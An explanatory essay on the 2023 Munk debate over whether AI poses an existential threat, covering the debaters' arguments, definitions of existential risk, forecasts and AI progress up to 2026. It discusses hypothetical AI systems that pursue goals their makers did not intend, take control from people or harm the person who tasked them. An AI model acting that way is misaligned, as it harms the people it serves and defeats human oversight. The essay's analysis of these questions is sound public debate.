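# The 2023 Munk debate on whether AI poses an existential threat

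## What was the Munk debate on AI, and who took part?

On 22 June 2023, four professors debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. An existential threat here means a threat of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution as the Pro team, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it as the Con team. All four did research on AI, and Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the organisers declared a narrow win for the Con team.

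### The series and its rule for naming a winner

The Munk Debates are public debates, usually two a year, in which invited speakers argue over a single motion before a paying audience. Peter Munk, who founded the mining company Barrick Gold, started them in 2008 with Rudyard Griffiths, an author and former television anchor. Before the 2023 debate, most motions concerned foreign policy, economics or party politics, and none on the main stage had been about AI.

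The series is a programme of the Aurea Foundation, a charity that Munk and his wife Melanie established in 2006, according to SourceWatch's *Aurea Foundation*. Munk Debates says in *Championing civil and substantive public debate* that members' donations and long-term support from the Munk family pay for the series. The foundation has a general political outlook. Its statement of purpose, reproduced in DeSmog's *Aurea Foundation*, lists strengthening the free market alongside democratic values and human rights.

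The audience votes on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that gains ground wins. The organisers call the change in the percentage in favour the swing. If 80% of a hall favours a motion at the start and 75% at the end, the opponents win, even though most of the hall still disagrees with them. The rule makes sense as a measure of persuasion because it discounts what people already believed, but it is hard on a team that starts far ahead, which has few people left to win over and many to lose. In earlier debates the swing had ranged from 0 to 28 points. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of -3% and a win for the Con team.

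### The evening

Tickets sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The organisers' listing, Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives a start time of 7 pm and an end time of either 8:30 or 8:45. It mentions no television broadcast or livestream, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the hall could watch live. A week after the debate, the organisers released it as a podcast of an hour and 33 minutes, *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023). According to *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a post on the technology blog Global Nerdy, a video of the debate was locked on one page but free on another.

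Griffiths moderated and first asked the audience to vote by scanning a QR code. Each debater then gave a six-minute opening statement and a shorter rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. Karl von Wendt, a viewer who sided with the Pro team, describes this format in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), but calls the rebuttals only "brief". Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* lists three minutes for each. That machine-made summary garbles the speakers' names and is unreliable on who said what, but its timetable fits the length of the recording. Tegmark spoke first, then LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell.

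Each debater had nine uninterrupted minutes before the discussion began, which is little time to explain to a general audience why a machine might or might not come to act against the people who built it. The phone vote at the end failed, so the organisers took the second ballot by email. Support for the resolution fell from 67% at the start to 64%.

Besides chairing the Munk Debates, Griffiths was executive director of The Hub, a Canadian outlet for policy news and analysis, according to Munk School's *Rudyard Griffiths*. He interviewed all four debaters before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the conversations. It also published a report on the result, which Munk Debates (2023) advertised on its own site on 28 June. The Hub's coverage, written by Griffiths or his staff, is therefore not independent of the organisers. The interviews are still valuable because Griffiths gave the debaters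 room to explain their views and asked each of them which opposing argument they took most seriously. However, they don't show what the debaters said on stage, where they had limited time and had to answer their opponents.

### What had happened that spring

The organisers began their description of the evening with ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI that had prompted much of the public's interest in the question. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network is a program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, which are set through training rather than by a programmer. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a procedure then adjusts its numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments,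 the network can write by predicting a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Further training, known as fine-tuning, gets it to answer questions instead of just continuing the text.

LeCun described the recipe in much these terms when Griffiths interviewed him. He added that the real surprises had come two or three years earlier, for researchers, and that the public noticed only when a company released a product. Bengio agreed with him about how the systems had come about, but not about how worried to be. He told Griffiths that the recent advances that had changed his mind came from more computing power and data, not from new science. But he could see GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solving puzzles it hadn't been trained on, and he concluded that researchers had already worked out part of what intelligence requires.

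In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose president was Tegmark, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which asked for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that about 1,100 prominent people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of the field, resigned from Google so that he could speak openly about the risks. The University of Toronto, where he is professor emeritus, later wrote that he had spent months warning of an existential threat from the rapid development of large language models.

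A one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran two of the companies building the most advanced systems. Tegmark told Griffiths he found this extremely encouraging, because his pessimism had come largely from seeing researchers dismiss the danger.

People outside the field were just as divided. At a Yale summit in the week before the debate, 119 chief executives answered a survey. Taylor reported that 42% of them thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, while the other 58% said this could never happen.

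### The four debaters

Bengio and LeCun were friends and long-standing colleagues. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Hinton for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Large language models are a product of that work. By June 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning the public about AI, while LeCun dismissed the warnings.

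Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He had also played a leading role in creating the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for the responsible development of AI. His alarm about superhuman AI (AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks) was recent. He told Griffiths that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to think it through only in the last few months, and that he should have paid attention sooner. According to a comment posted in his name under von Wendt's essay, he had read a few papers on AI safety over about a decade but had only lately begun to write about it. He was worried about a future system that was smarter than people and easy for many of them to obtain, because he thought it almost certain that somebody would then instruct it badly or maliciously. He did not think GPT-4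 was dangerous by itself.

Tegmark had held his view for much longer. He is a Swedish-born physicist and cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had moved into machine learning research and written a popular book on the future of AI, *Life 3.0*. The organisers introduced him as having "spearheaded" the pause letter with Musk. He said in the interview that it had always seemed obvious to him that people could lose control of an AI vastly smarter than themselves, but he had not foreseen the public's calm about it. In his book a group uses AI to take over the world in secret, because he could not imagine then that society would let companies announce such an ambition openly. By that June he was as much a campaigner as a scientist, and he told Griffiths that he was one of many who had called for a pause so that regulation could catch up.

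LeCun was a vice-president and the chief AI scientist of Meta, the parent company of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. He was known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which computers use to recognise images. Nine days before the debate, at a press event in Paris, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reported. In the same talk he granted that machines would one day outsmart people, though not for many years. He mainly argued, there and in the interview with Griffiths, that nobody can yet say how to make human-level AI safe because nobody has invented it, just as nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe. He also argued against restricting access to AI research. He was the only one of the four debaters who took part as an employee of a technology company, and his views suited Meta, which was developing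 AI itself. This is a reason to check his arguments with some care, though it doesn't refute them.

Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. She worked on abstraction and analogy-making in people and machines, and had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) for general readers. She was more sceptical than LeCun, who expected machines more intelligent than people and trusted engineers to make them safe. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough in the near future to replace people across the board. She told Griffiths that existing systems have no desires or agency of their own. She thought that AI could magnify disinformation and bias, and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this came near an existential threat. She considered talk of AI killing off humanity harmful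 in itself, because it could distort how people think about the technology and deprive them of some of its benefits.

### An earlier round in 2021

Mitchell had argued this side before, in an episode of the Munk Debates podcast. Her opponent was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announced the episode in February of that year. The motion was similar to the 2023 one. According to the episode's notes, Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, it was that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time.

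Much of their dispute concerned alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. This is difficult because a system works towards the goal that somebody wrote down or trained into it, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. Say the owner of a website wants a program that shows readers things they will value. He can't measure value, so he has the program maximise clicks. If articles that provoke outrage get more clicks than good ones, the program will show readers those instead. Bengio made the same point to Griffiths in 2023, saying that we can write something down, but there is going to be a mismatch.

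A listener's essay, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, has the fullest account of what the two disputed. Mitchell described an extreme case in which someone gives a general-purpose AI a simple task and it burns up all the energy in the universe to carry it out. She said such a machine would lack common sense that even people have, and it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. She argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant. Russell answered that a powerful system could plausibly have harmful goals as well as beneficial ones. The claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently is called the orthogonality thesis. He added that it seems very hard to put what people mean by "good" into one objective fixed in advance.

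The listener thought Russell and Mitchell were using "intelligence" in two different senses. Russell meant the capacity to steer the future towards many different goals, and Mitchell meant something that includes being helpful. If so, her argument shows less than it seems to, because a machine that can do enormous damage is just as dangerous if we don't call it intelligent. On a stronger reading, her argument is that a machine too obtuse to understand a plain request would also be too obtuse to overpower anyone. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI might understand what people mean by their instructions and still never correct the goals that training gave it, much as a person can discover what their parents wanted them to want and keep their own desires. Neither her argument nor the reply depends on any particular system, and by von Wendt's account, Mitchell argued again in 2023 that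 a superhuman AI would be smart enough to know what we really want.

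## What would have to be true for the resolution to hold?

The moderator defined "existential" for the audience, but nobody settled how likely a danger has to be before it "poses a threat", how soon it has to come, or whether to take into account people's efforts to prevent it. Two people with the same expectations about AI could therefore vote on opposite sides of the resolution.

### What counts as existential

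After the opening statements and rebuttals, Griffiths read out a definition of existential risk by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential. The wording in Video Highlight's summary is closer to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which counts a risk as existential if it could bring about "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or could permanently destroy most of that life's chances of a good future.

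Humanity could survive an existential catastrophe. Bostrom includes a civilisation that stagnates permanently, and one that develops its technology fully but in a dismal form that nobody can undo. A future in which people survive but machines permanently make every important decision, leaving people worse off, could also qualify. Bengio seems to have relied on this in his opening statement, where he counted losing control of our own destiny as an existential risk.

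"Earth-originating intelligent life" is an odd phrase for a debate about AI, since a machine that killed everyone would arguably be intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom chose it to include descendants of ours who no longer belonged to our species, but he still counted humanity being killed by such a machine as extinction. His 2002 list of ways to go extinct includes a badly programmed superhuman AI that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

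Somebody raised the case of an AI that killed 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. Video Highlight does not identify the speakers here. One debater apparently held that this would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential, and another replied that a system smarter than us, against which we had no easy defence, might kill 1% or 100%. Under Bostrom's definition, 80 million deaths would not be enough to make a disaster existential. He separates global disasters that humanity can recover from, which he calls endurable, from terminal ones, and points out that the two world wars barely show on a graph of world population.

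His reason for drawing the line there comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to 99% is the larger one. Parfit thought the step from 99% to everyone was far larger, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom estimates that this would mean the loss of about 10^16 future lives, assuming a billion people at a time could otherwise live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century.

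*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and left out disasters that cause mass suffering without extinction. Bostrom answers that calling a disaster endurable doesn't make it acceptable. Griffiths told Mitchell in The Hub's interview that the organisers wanted a high bar. The high bar favoured the Con team, because a voter who expected AI to start a war that killed 80 million people should still have voted no. The reply about 1% or 100% has some force against that voter. If nothing about a system limits the damage to 1%, the worst case has some probability, but nobody on stage could say how much.

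If Video Highlight has the order of events right, the audience cast its first vote before hearing any definition at all.

### How likely is likely enough

Bostrom describes a risk by its scope, severity and probability, but only scope and severity decide whether it is existential. In 2002 he added that a risk exists if there is some subjective probability of a bad outcome. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which caused some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people had to decide based on what they knew then.

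Tegmark made much the same argument in his closing statement. According to Video Highlight, he told the audience that voting yes did not require certainty, and that any probability above zero would do. This standard is so weak that all four debaters should have voted yes, since LeCun granted that nobody could disprove the catastrophic scenarios, and a Con speaker, apparently Mitchell, said that she couldn't claim the risk was zero. Even Bostrom leaves solar flares and supernovae off his list of ways to go extinct as too unlikely. Tegmark didn't need so weak a standard, since von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, understood him to put the probability above 10%.

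LeCun called the risk negligible and compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out. Von Wendt recalled in a reply to a commenter that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, but von Wendt didn't mention a period. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, cites an estimate from the book *The Precipice* of about 1 in a million for the next century. The two figures agree if Tegmark meant the risk per year.

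The comparison makes LeCun's view seem more precise than it was. Scientists can use past impacts and physical models to estimate the danger from asteroids, but there is no such record for superhuman AI. Bostrom, whose definition Griffiths had read out, also lists asteroid strikes among the existential risks, as "real but very small", so LeCun, taken literally, conceded the resolution. A fairer reading is that he used "threat" in its everyday sense, to mean a danger serious enough to act on. The organisers had put "threat" in the resolution, but Bostrom defined "risk", and Griffiths said "existential risk" when he put the resolution to LeCun in The Hub's interview. A remote danger is still a risk, but people don't usually call something a threat unless they think it might really happen.

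According to von Wendt, Mitchell gave no number, though he thought hers would have been lower than the one for the asteroid. His table of the debaters' positions originally gave Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe as 10–50%. The comment posted in Bengio's name corrected this. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and Bengio had got it from a show of hands he took among researchers at a workshop. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and most had little or no exposure to AI safety.

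The correction matters because the probability of catastrophe is the chance that superhuman AI arrives multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does. If the chance of disaster is 10%, a 10–50% chance of arrival gives a 1–5% chance of catastrophe. If it is one in a thousand, the result is 0.01–0.05%. The workshop poll is not strong evidence even about arrival, since the researchers voted by raising their hands and could see how their colleagues voted, and the comment gives neither the size of the group nor the period they were considering. The poll does avoid one source of bias, because these researchers had not come to the workshop out of existing worry about AI.

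Some people argue that with stakes this large, the exact probability hardly matters. A commenter under Byrnes's post calculated that a 0.0001% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and thought that anyone offering reassurance should have to be very sure. Bostrom gets a much larger figure by counting future people. With 10^16 lives at stake, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would save, on average, 10^16 × 10^-8 lives, or 100 million. Another commenter objected that demanding so much certainty comes close to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. As a reading of the resolution, this objection seems right to me, because large stakes can make a remote danger worth studying without making it likely.

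### Over what period

The resolution gives no date. The closest the organisers came to one was in their podcast description, which mentions losing control of AI in "some not-so-distant future". The omission makes a large difference because even a small risk accumulates. A danger with a 0.1% chance of striking each year has about a 2% chance of striking within 20 years and about a 9.5% chance within a century.

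Mitchell argued that AI posed no existential threat in the foreseeable future, but Byrnes noted that she never said how many years that was. She told The Hub that she couldn't tell what AI would be like in 500 years. So she denied a narrower claim than the one on the ballot, and a voter could have agreed with her and still voted yes. Tegmark, by contrast, apparently told the audience that superhuman AI could take power away from people whether it came in 5, 20 or even 300 years. Bengio told Griffiths that he would worry even if it were 20 years off, because preparing takes so long, and he pointed to the decades people had spent doing little about climate change.

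To show that an existential threat needn't be imminent, Byrnes, who sided with the Pro team, imagined astronomers in 2023 finding a meteor on course to hit Earth in 2123. Everyone would call that an existential threat. A commenter replied that people would accept it because several space agencies could publish their calculations, and nobody can do the same for AI. That is a good reason not to treat AI like the meteor, but the example still establishes Byrnes's point, which was only about timing.

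There is still something to be said for a limit. The verb in the resolution is in the present tense, and the further ahead one looks, the less today's research has to do with whatever machines exist by then. Over 500 years hardly any evidence could count for or against. A few decades seems a sensible compromise, since it covers the time people would need to prepare. (When the debaters expected superhuman AI to arrive is another matter, and they disagreed about that too.)

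### Before or after people try to prevent it

LeCun's answer depended heavily on what he thought people would do. If superhuman AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, he told Griffiths, "we're just not going to build it". He doubted that large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, but said that if they did, they would be "intrinsically unsafe" and people would abandon them. As a precedent, he cited the nuclear-powered car, which people seriously considered building in the 1950s but gave up as too dangerous.

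According to Video Highlight, Bengio replied on stage that anyone who proposes a solution has admitted there is a problem. He was judging the danger before anyone deals with it, while LeCun was judging what would remain afterwards.

Byrnes illustrated LeCun's reading with a parody. If every human jumped off a cliff at the same moment, humanity would be extinct, but nobody calls this an existential risk, because it isn't going to happen and we need no laws or campaigns to stop it. Byrnes thought LeCun saw AI in roughly this way, believing that ordinary people and institutions would avoid the disaster just by behaving as they always have.

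This reading of the resolution is coherent, and it is clearly right for cliffs. But a person who jumps off a cliff kills only himself, and he knows what will happen. A company might build a dangerous AI system believing it was safe, and if the system was powerful enough, that one mistake could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The nuclear car is a better comparison, but it helps LeCun less than he thought, because people gave it up when they recognised the danger. LeCun can't use the care he expected people to take as a reason to tell them AI isn't dangerous if they would take that care only because they believed it was.

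A commenter under Byrnes's post wanted to weigh the catastrophes AI might prevent against those it might cause. Byrnes replied that the two should be estimated separately. AI could be an existential threat and still lower the total risk to humanity, for example by stopping a pandemic. Someone who believed this would vote yes on the resolution but oppose any halt to research.

### Who has to prove what

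Because so much was undefined, each side tried to put the burden of proof on the other. Mitchell said in her opening statement that people should judge the threat by scientific evidence and data, and that the case for extinction was unfounded speculation. She compared it to calls to restrict vaccines because of baseless fears.

The Con team's other comparison, apparently LeCun's, was with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot. Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to find, is orbiting the Sun. Nobody can disprove the claim, but that is no reason to believe it, and the person making it has to produce the evidence. LeCun said that nobody can disprove the stories in which AI wipes out humanity either.

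Bengio replied that there is no evidence of a teapot, but there is plain evidence that AI systems have been getting more intelligent. This answers half of the objection well. A trend in capabilities is evidence that superhuman AI may arrive, but not that it would harm us, and Bengio needed his separate arguments about goals and misuse to show that. A commenter under Byrnes's post left the same gap when he said that a 5% chance of superhuman AI within 20 years would be enough to make safety an urgent problem. He may be right, but his conclusion also depends on how likely such an AI would be to cause disaster.

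If Mitchell was demanding direct evidence, no amount of danger could have satisfied her, because nobody can observe human extinction and then report on it. She could reasonably ask for evidence about the steps leading to it, such as whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. But a lack of evidence doesn't make the probability of extinction low. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may have a hungry lion in it. If you can't tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty.

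He has a more formal version of this, which bears on LeCun's "negligible". Suppose an expert argues that the risk is one in a million. One also has to allow for the expert being wrong:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

If the argument has a 99% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.05%. That is one in 2,000, about 500 times the expert's figure of one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. But the 5% is invented, and a suitably invented number could make vaccines or teapots look alarming too. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a very small number that rests on a single argument, but it doesn't provide the right number.

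Tegmark wanted to shift the burden of proof to the Con team. In his rebuttal he asked them for extraordinary evidence that AI was not a threat, and later he compared AI to medicine. A drug company must persuade a regulator that a new drug is safe before selling it, and he thought the makers of powerful AI should have to do the same. One viewer, commenting under von Wendt's essay, considered this shift unfair.

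Tegmark's proposal makes sense as a rule for companies, because a company knows the most about its product and profits from selling it, while other people bear much of the risk. But a regulator who keeps an untested drug off the shelves is saying only that he doesn't yet know whether it is deadly. The audience in Toronto was voting on whether a statement was true, and not knowing whether it is true supports neither side. Tegmark had a good argument for testing AI before its release, but he used it as an argument for the resolution.

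### One voter, both answers

A voter might think there is a 30% chance that superhuman AI arrives within 20 years and an 80% chance that it arrives within a century. If it does arrive, she puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% if nobody makes a special effort to prevent one, and at 1% if people take the care she expects. Multiplying these gives her four estimates of the risk, ranging from 0.3% to 8%.

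| Period | With no special effort | With the care she expects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3% | 0.3% |
| A century | 8% | 0.8% |

By Tegmark's closing standard, she votes yes whichever figure she uses. If she thinks a danger must reach 1% to "pose a threat", she votes yes when she ignores prevention and no when she accounts for it. If her threshold is 5%, she votes yes only when she looks a century ahead and ignores prevention. And if she mistakes the probability of arrival for the probability of catastrophe, as happened with Bengio's figure in von Wendt's table, she will put the risk over the next 20 years at 30%, ten times her highest real estimate for that period.

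She can also vote with LeCun without agreeing with him. Her lowest figure for the century, 0.8%, is 8,000 times the asteroid estimate that Byrnes cites. Even 0.3% of 8 billion people is 24 million expected deaths, and she might well want governments to spend a lot to prevent them.

Suppose an audience member arrived thinking about what AI could do if nobody took care, and voted yes. Suppose LeCun then persuaded her to count the care people would take, and she voted no by email the next day. The organisers would have recorded her as someone the Con team had won over, although she had not changed any of her estimates.

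## How soon did the debaters expect superhuman AI?

None of the four debaters gave the audience a date for superhuman AI. Bengio thought it could take anywhere from a few years to a few decades, and Tegmark thought it might be very close. LeCun expected machines to match people eventually, but not through language models. Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. Tegmark asked the Con team how likely machines were to replace people at most tasks within 20 years, but to judge by Video Highlight, neither of them gave a number.

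### The four expectations

Bengio began by telling the audience that the brain is a biological machine, so there is no scientific reason why people couldn't build another machine as clever. He also expected such a machine to have advantages over humans, because digital computers can share what they learn. Engineers can make many copies of a trained network, train them on different material at the same time, and combine the results.

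Bengio told The Hub that the machines still lacked "System 2", psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thought, as opposed to the quick intuition of System 1. GPT-4 seemed to Bengio to be all intuition. It gave answers that were usually good and sometimes completely wrong, whereas a person can examine a thought before speaking and decide to qualify it. Many researchers were trying to add System 2, and he didn't know how long they would need. In a public conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he said it could take a few years or it could take decades, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*. Von Wendt and Byrnes both attribute a narrower estimate to him, of 5 to 20 years.

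Bengio's point about the brain doesn't indicate when superhuman AI would arrive. A Con speaker, apparently Mitchell, granted that people could build human-level intelligence in principle, and added that human intelligence is specialised for human needs and societies. So Bengio's timing depended on how hard System 2 would turn out to be, and he admitted he was guessing.

Tegmark argued that experts had already underestimated how fast AI would progress. He told Griffiths that three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought it would take decades for a machine to master language and pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He said this had already happened. The test has no official form, so whether GPT-4 had passed it depends on how long the judge gets and how hard the judge tries. When Griffiths brought up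 LeCun's remark that AI systems had the equivalent of a rat's brain, Tegmark replied that rats can't translate English into Chinese. He also said many people expected superhuman AI "in two years, or maybe even next year". It had not arrived by June 2025, two years after the debate.

LeCun told Griffiths he thought Hinton had become alarmed because Hinton had cut his own estimate from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. LeCun gave no estimate himself, and other people's accounts of his view don't fit well with his public statements. Bengio counted him among the experts who thought machines smarter than us could come in just a few years, and Byrnes understood him to allow for human-level AI in 5 to 20. Yet in Paris that same month LeCun had said it was many years off. He was much clearer about language models, which he thought lacked essential components, including the ability to reason and plan.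 In a conversation with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he had also argued against relying on them.

Mitchell had two reasons to doubt that superhuman AI would come soon. The first was that people learn much of what they know through their bodies. Babies push, drop and grab things to see what happens, and hardly anyone writes down what they find out. She told Griffiths that a language model trained passively on text can't have that kind of knowledge. The second was that people had made similar predictions about superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s and, she told the audience, had been wrong. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the real difference between her and LeCun was that she thought superhuman AI too distant to take seriously now, and he apparently didn't. Byrnes took her to believe that LeCun's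 own research programme would fail too.

Her point about bodies is strong against systems that learn only from text, but weaker against AI research as a whole, the subject of the resolution, because researchers can also train machines on images, video and robot movements. Byrnes, who agreed with her that language models were a dead end, pointed out that others were already working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and learning through a body.

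### Past failures and past surprises

Mitchell's appeal to history is weaker than it sounds. Everyone who predicted superhuman AI for 1980 was wrong whether it arrives in 2035 or 2135, so their failure is not evidence for either date over the other.

They do tell us that the problem was harder than its founders thought, and a simple calculation gives some idea of how much weight that deserves. Researchers had tried for 67 years by 2023, counting from 1956, when the field got its name. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success from nothing but a run of failures. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is:

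m / (n + m + 1)

If each year counts as an attempt, the chance of success within 20 years of the debate is 20/88, or about 23%. This is too high, because the rule assumes that the founders had a 50% chance of success in their first year. Starting from a 1 in 300 chance instead gives about 5%. Neither figure is a serious forecast, since the method leaves out what people have learned about AI. But someone who knew only about the failures would still have no grounds for ruling out superhuman AI within 20 years.

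Mitchell could fairly use the early predictions to argue that AI researchers are often overconfident, and that an audience shouldn't believe a date just because a distinguished scientist offers it. One commenter on von Wendt's essay thought she relied mainly on the fact that past fears had been overblown, while the Pro team had also pointed to the speed of recent progress.

Tegmark's argument from surprise has much the same limits. If researchers expected a machine to take decades to master language and it took three years, their other long estimates deserve less trust, but it doesn't follow that everything else will come early. Other advances would be more likely to come early if mastering language were most of the way to superhuman AI, which LeCun and Mitchell denied. Tegmark had also picked a case where experts underestimated the pace of progress. He was more balanced in his closing statement,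 where he said that scientists had erred in both directions and gave nuclear energy and space exploration as examples.

His two arguments conflict, though, because if experts are bad at predicting AI, then the many predictions of superhuman AI within two years are poor evidence that it was imminent. Past mistakes about timing also give Mitchell no reason to be confident in her own long estimate. Byrnes thought nobody should be 99% sure that an advance in AI is more than 30 years away, or 99% sure that it is less than 30 years away. He noted that 30 years before the debate, people bragged about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory, and deep learning was an obscure part of the field. The failed predictions and the unexpected progress together support a wide range of dates, which is roughly what Bengio gave.

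### LeCun's five-year bet

LeCun did make one prediction with a deadline. Before the debate he told Griffiths, "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear". He expected people to replace them with systems that were easier to control and could perhaps reason and plan. He seems to have said something similar on stage, because a commenter under von Wendt's essay praised his "audacious concrete prediction" that language models would soon be obsolete.

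"Autoregressive" is the technical name for the way language models write, choosing each word in light of the ones before it. Given "The cat sat on the", a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 40% to "mat" and 10% to "sofa". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(whole sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

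In a January 2025 World Economic Forum panel, *Debating technology*, LeCun explained why he didn't expect this method to be enough. A computer can't be certain which word comes next, but it can list all the candidates and give each a probability. He said the same approach becomes completely intractable with video. A language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 words and word fragments, while a grey image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Companies do sell programs that generate video, but producing one believable clip of a falling glass is easier than predicting what will happen to a particular glass.

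The five years end in June 2028, which is 20 months away as of October 2026. Language models still power the chatbots that people use every day, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is still developing the kind of system he expects to replace them. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he still considers language models a dead end.

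He is therefore likely to lose the bet as he worded it. At the 2025 panel, he had already said he expected a new kind of architecture to emerge within three to five years, between 2028 and 2030. That forecast was more cautious because a new architecture can emerge without the old one disappearing. He and Griffiths also never agreed on what would count as disappearing. If companies in 2028 use language models as one part of a larger system that plans by other means, LeCun could claim to have been half right.

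### What had changed by October 2026

Language models got better at reasoning while remaining autoregressive. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Companies train such models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and strengthen the patterns of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Because the model uses its earlier reasoning as it writes, it can detect a mistake and try another approach. This is close to what Bengio meant by looking at a thought before speaking, which he had called the missing ingredient about a year and a half earlier. The models still make confident mistakes, so they may still lack part of what he meant by System 2.

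METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt them. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the model that had so impressed Bengio and Tegmark, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. METR later made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it reported at least 16 hours. That is about 270 times GPT-4's figure, or eight doublings in three years. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

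The ARC Prize Foundation's tests come closer to Mitchell's subject, abstraction and analogy. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are little help. The puzzles are harder versions of those in ARC-AGI-1, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%.

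ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, a little like Mitchell's babies learning by dropping things. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

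Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, with different software around it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the higher score relied on features OpenAI had designed to manage what information the model keeps available during a game. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. Changing the software moved the score by 37 points, which is a reason not to treat either number as a measure of the model's intelligence. The rise from 0.5% is still very large and hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't learn to cope with unfamiliar situations.

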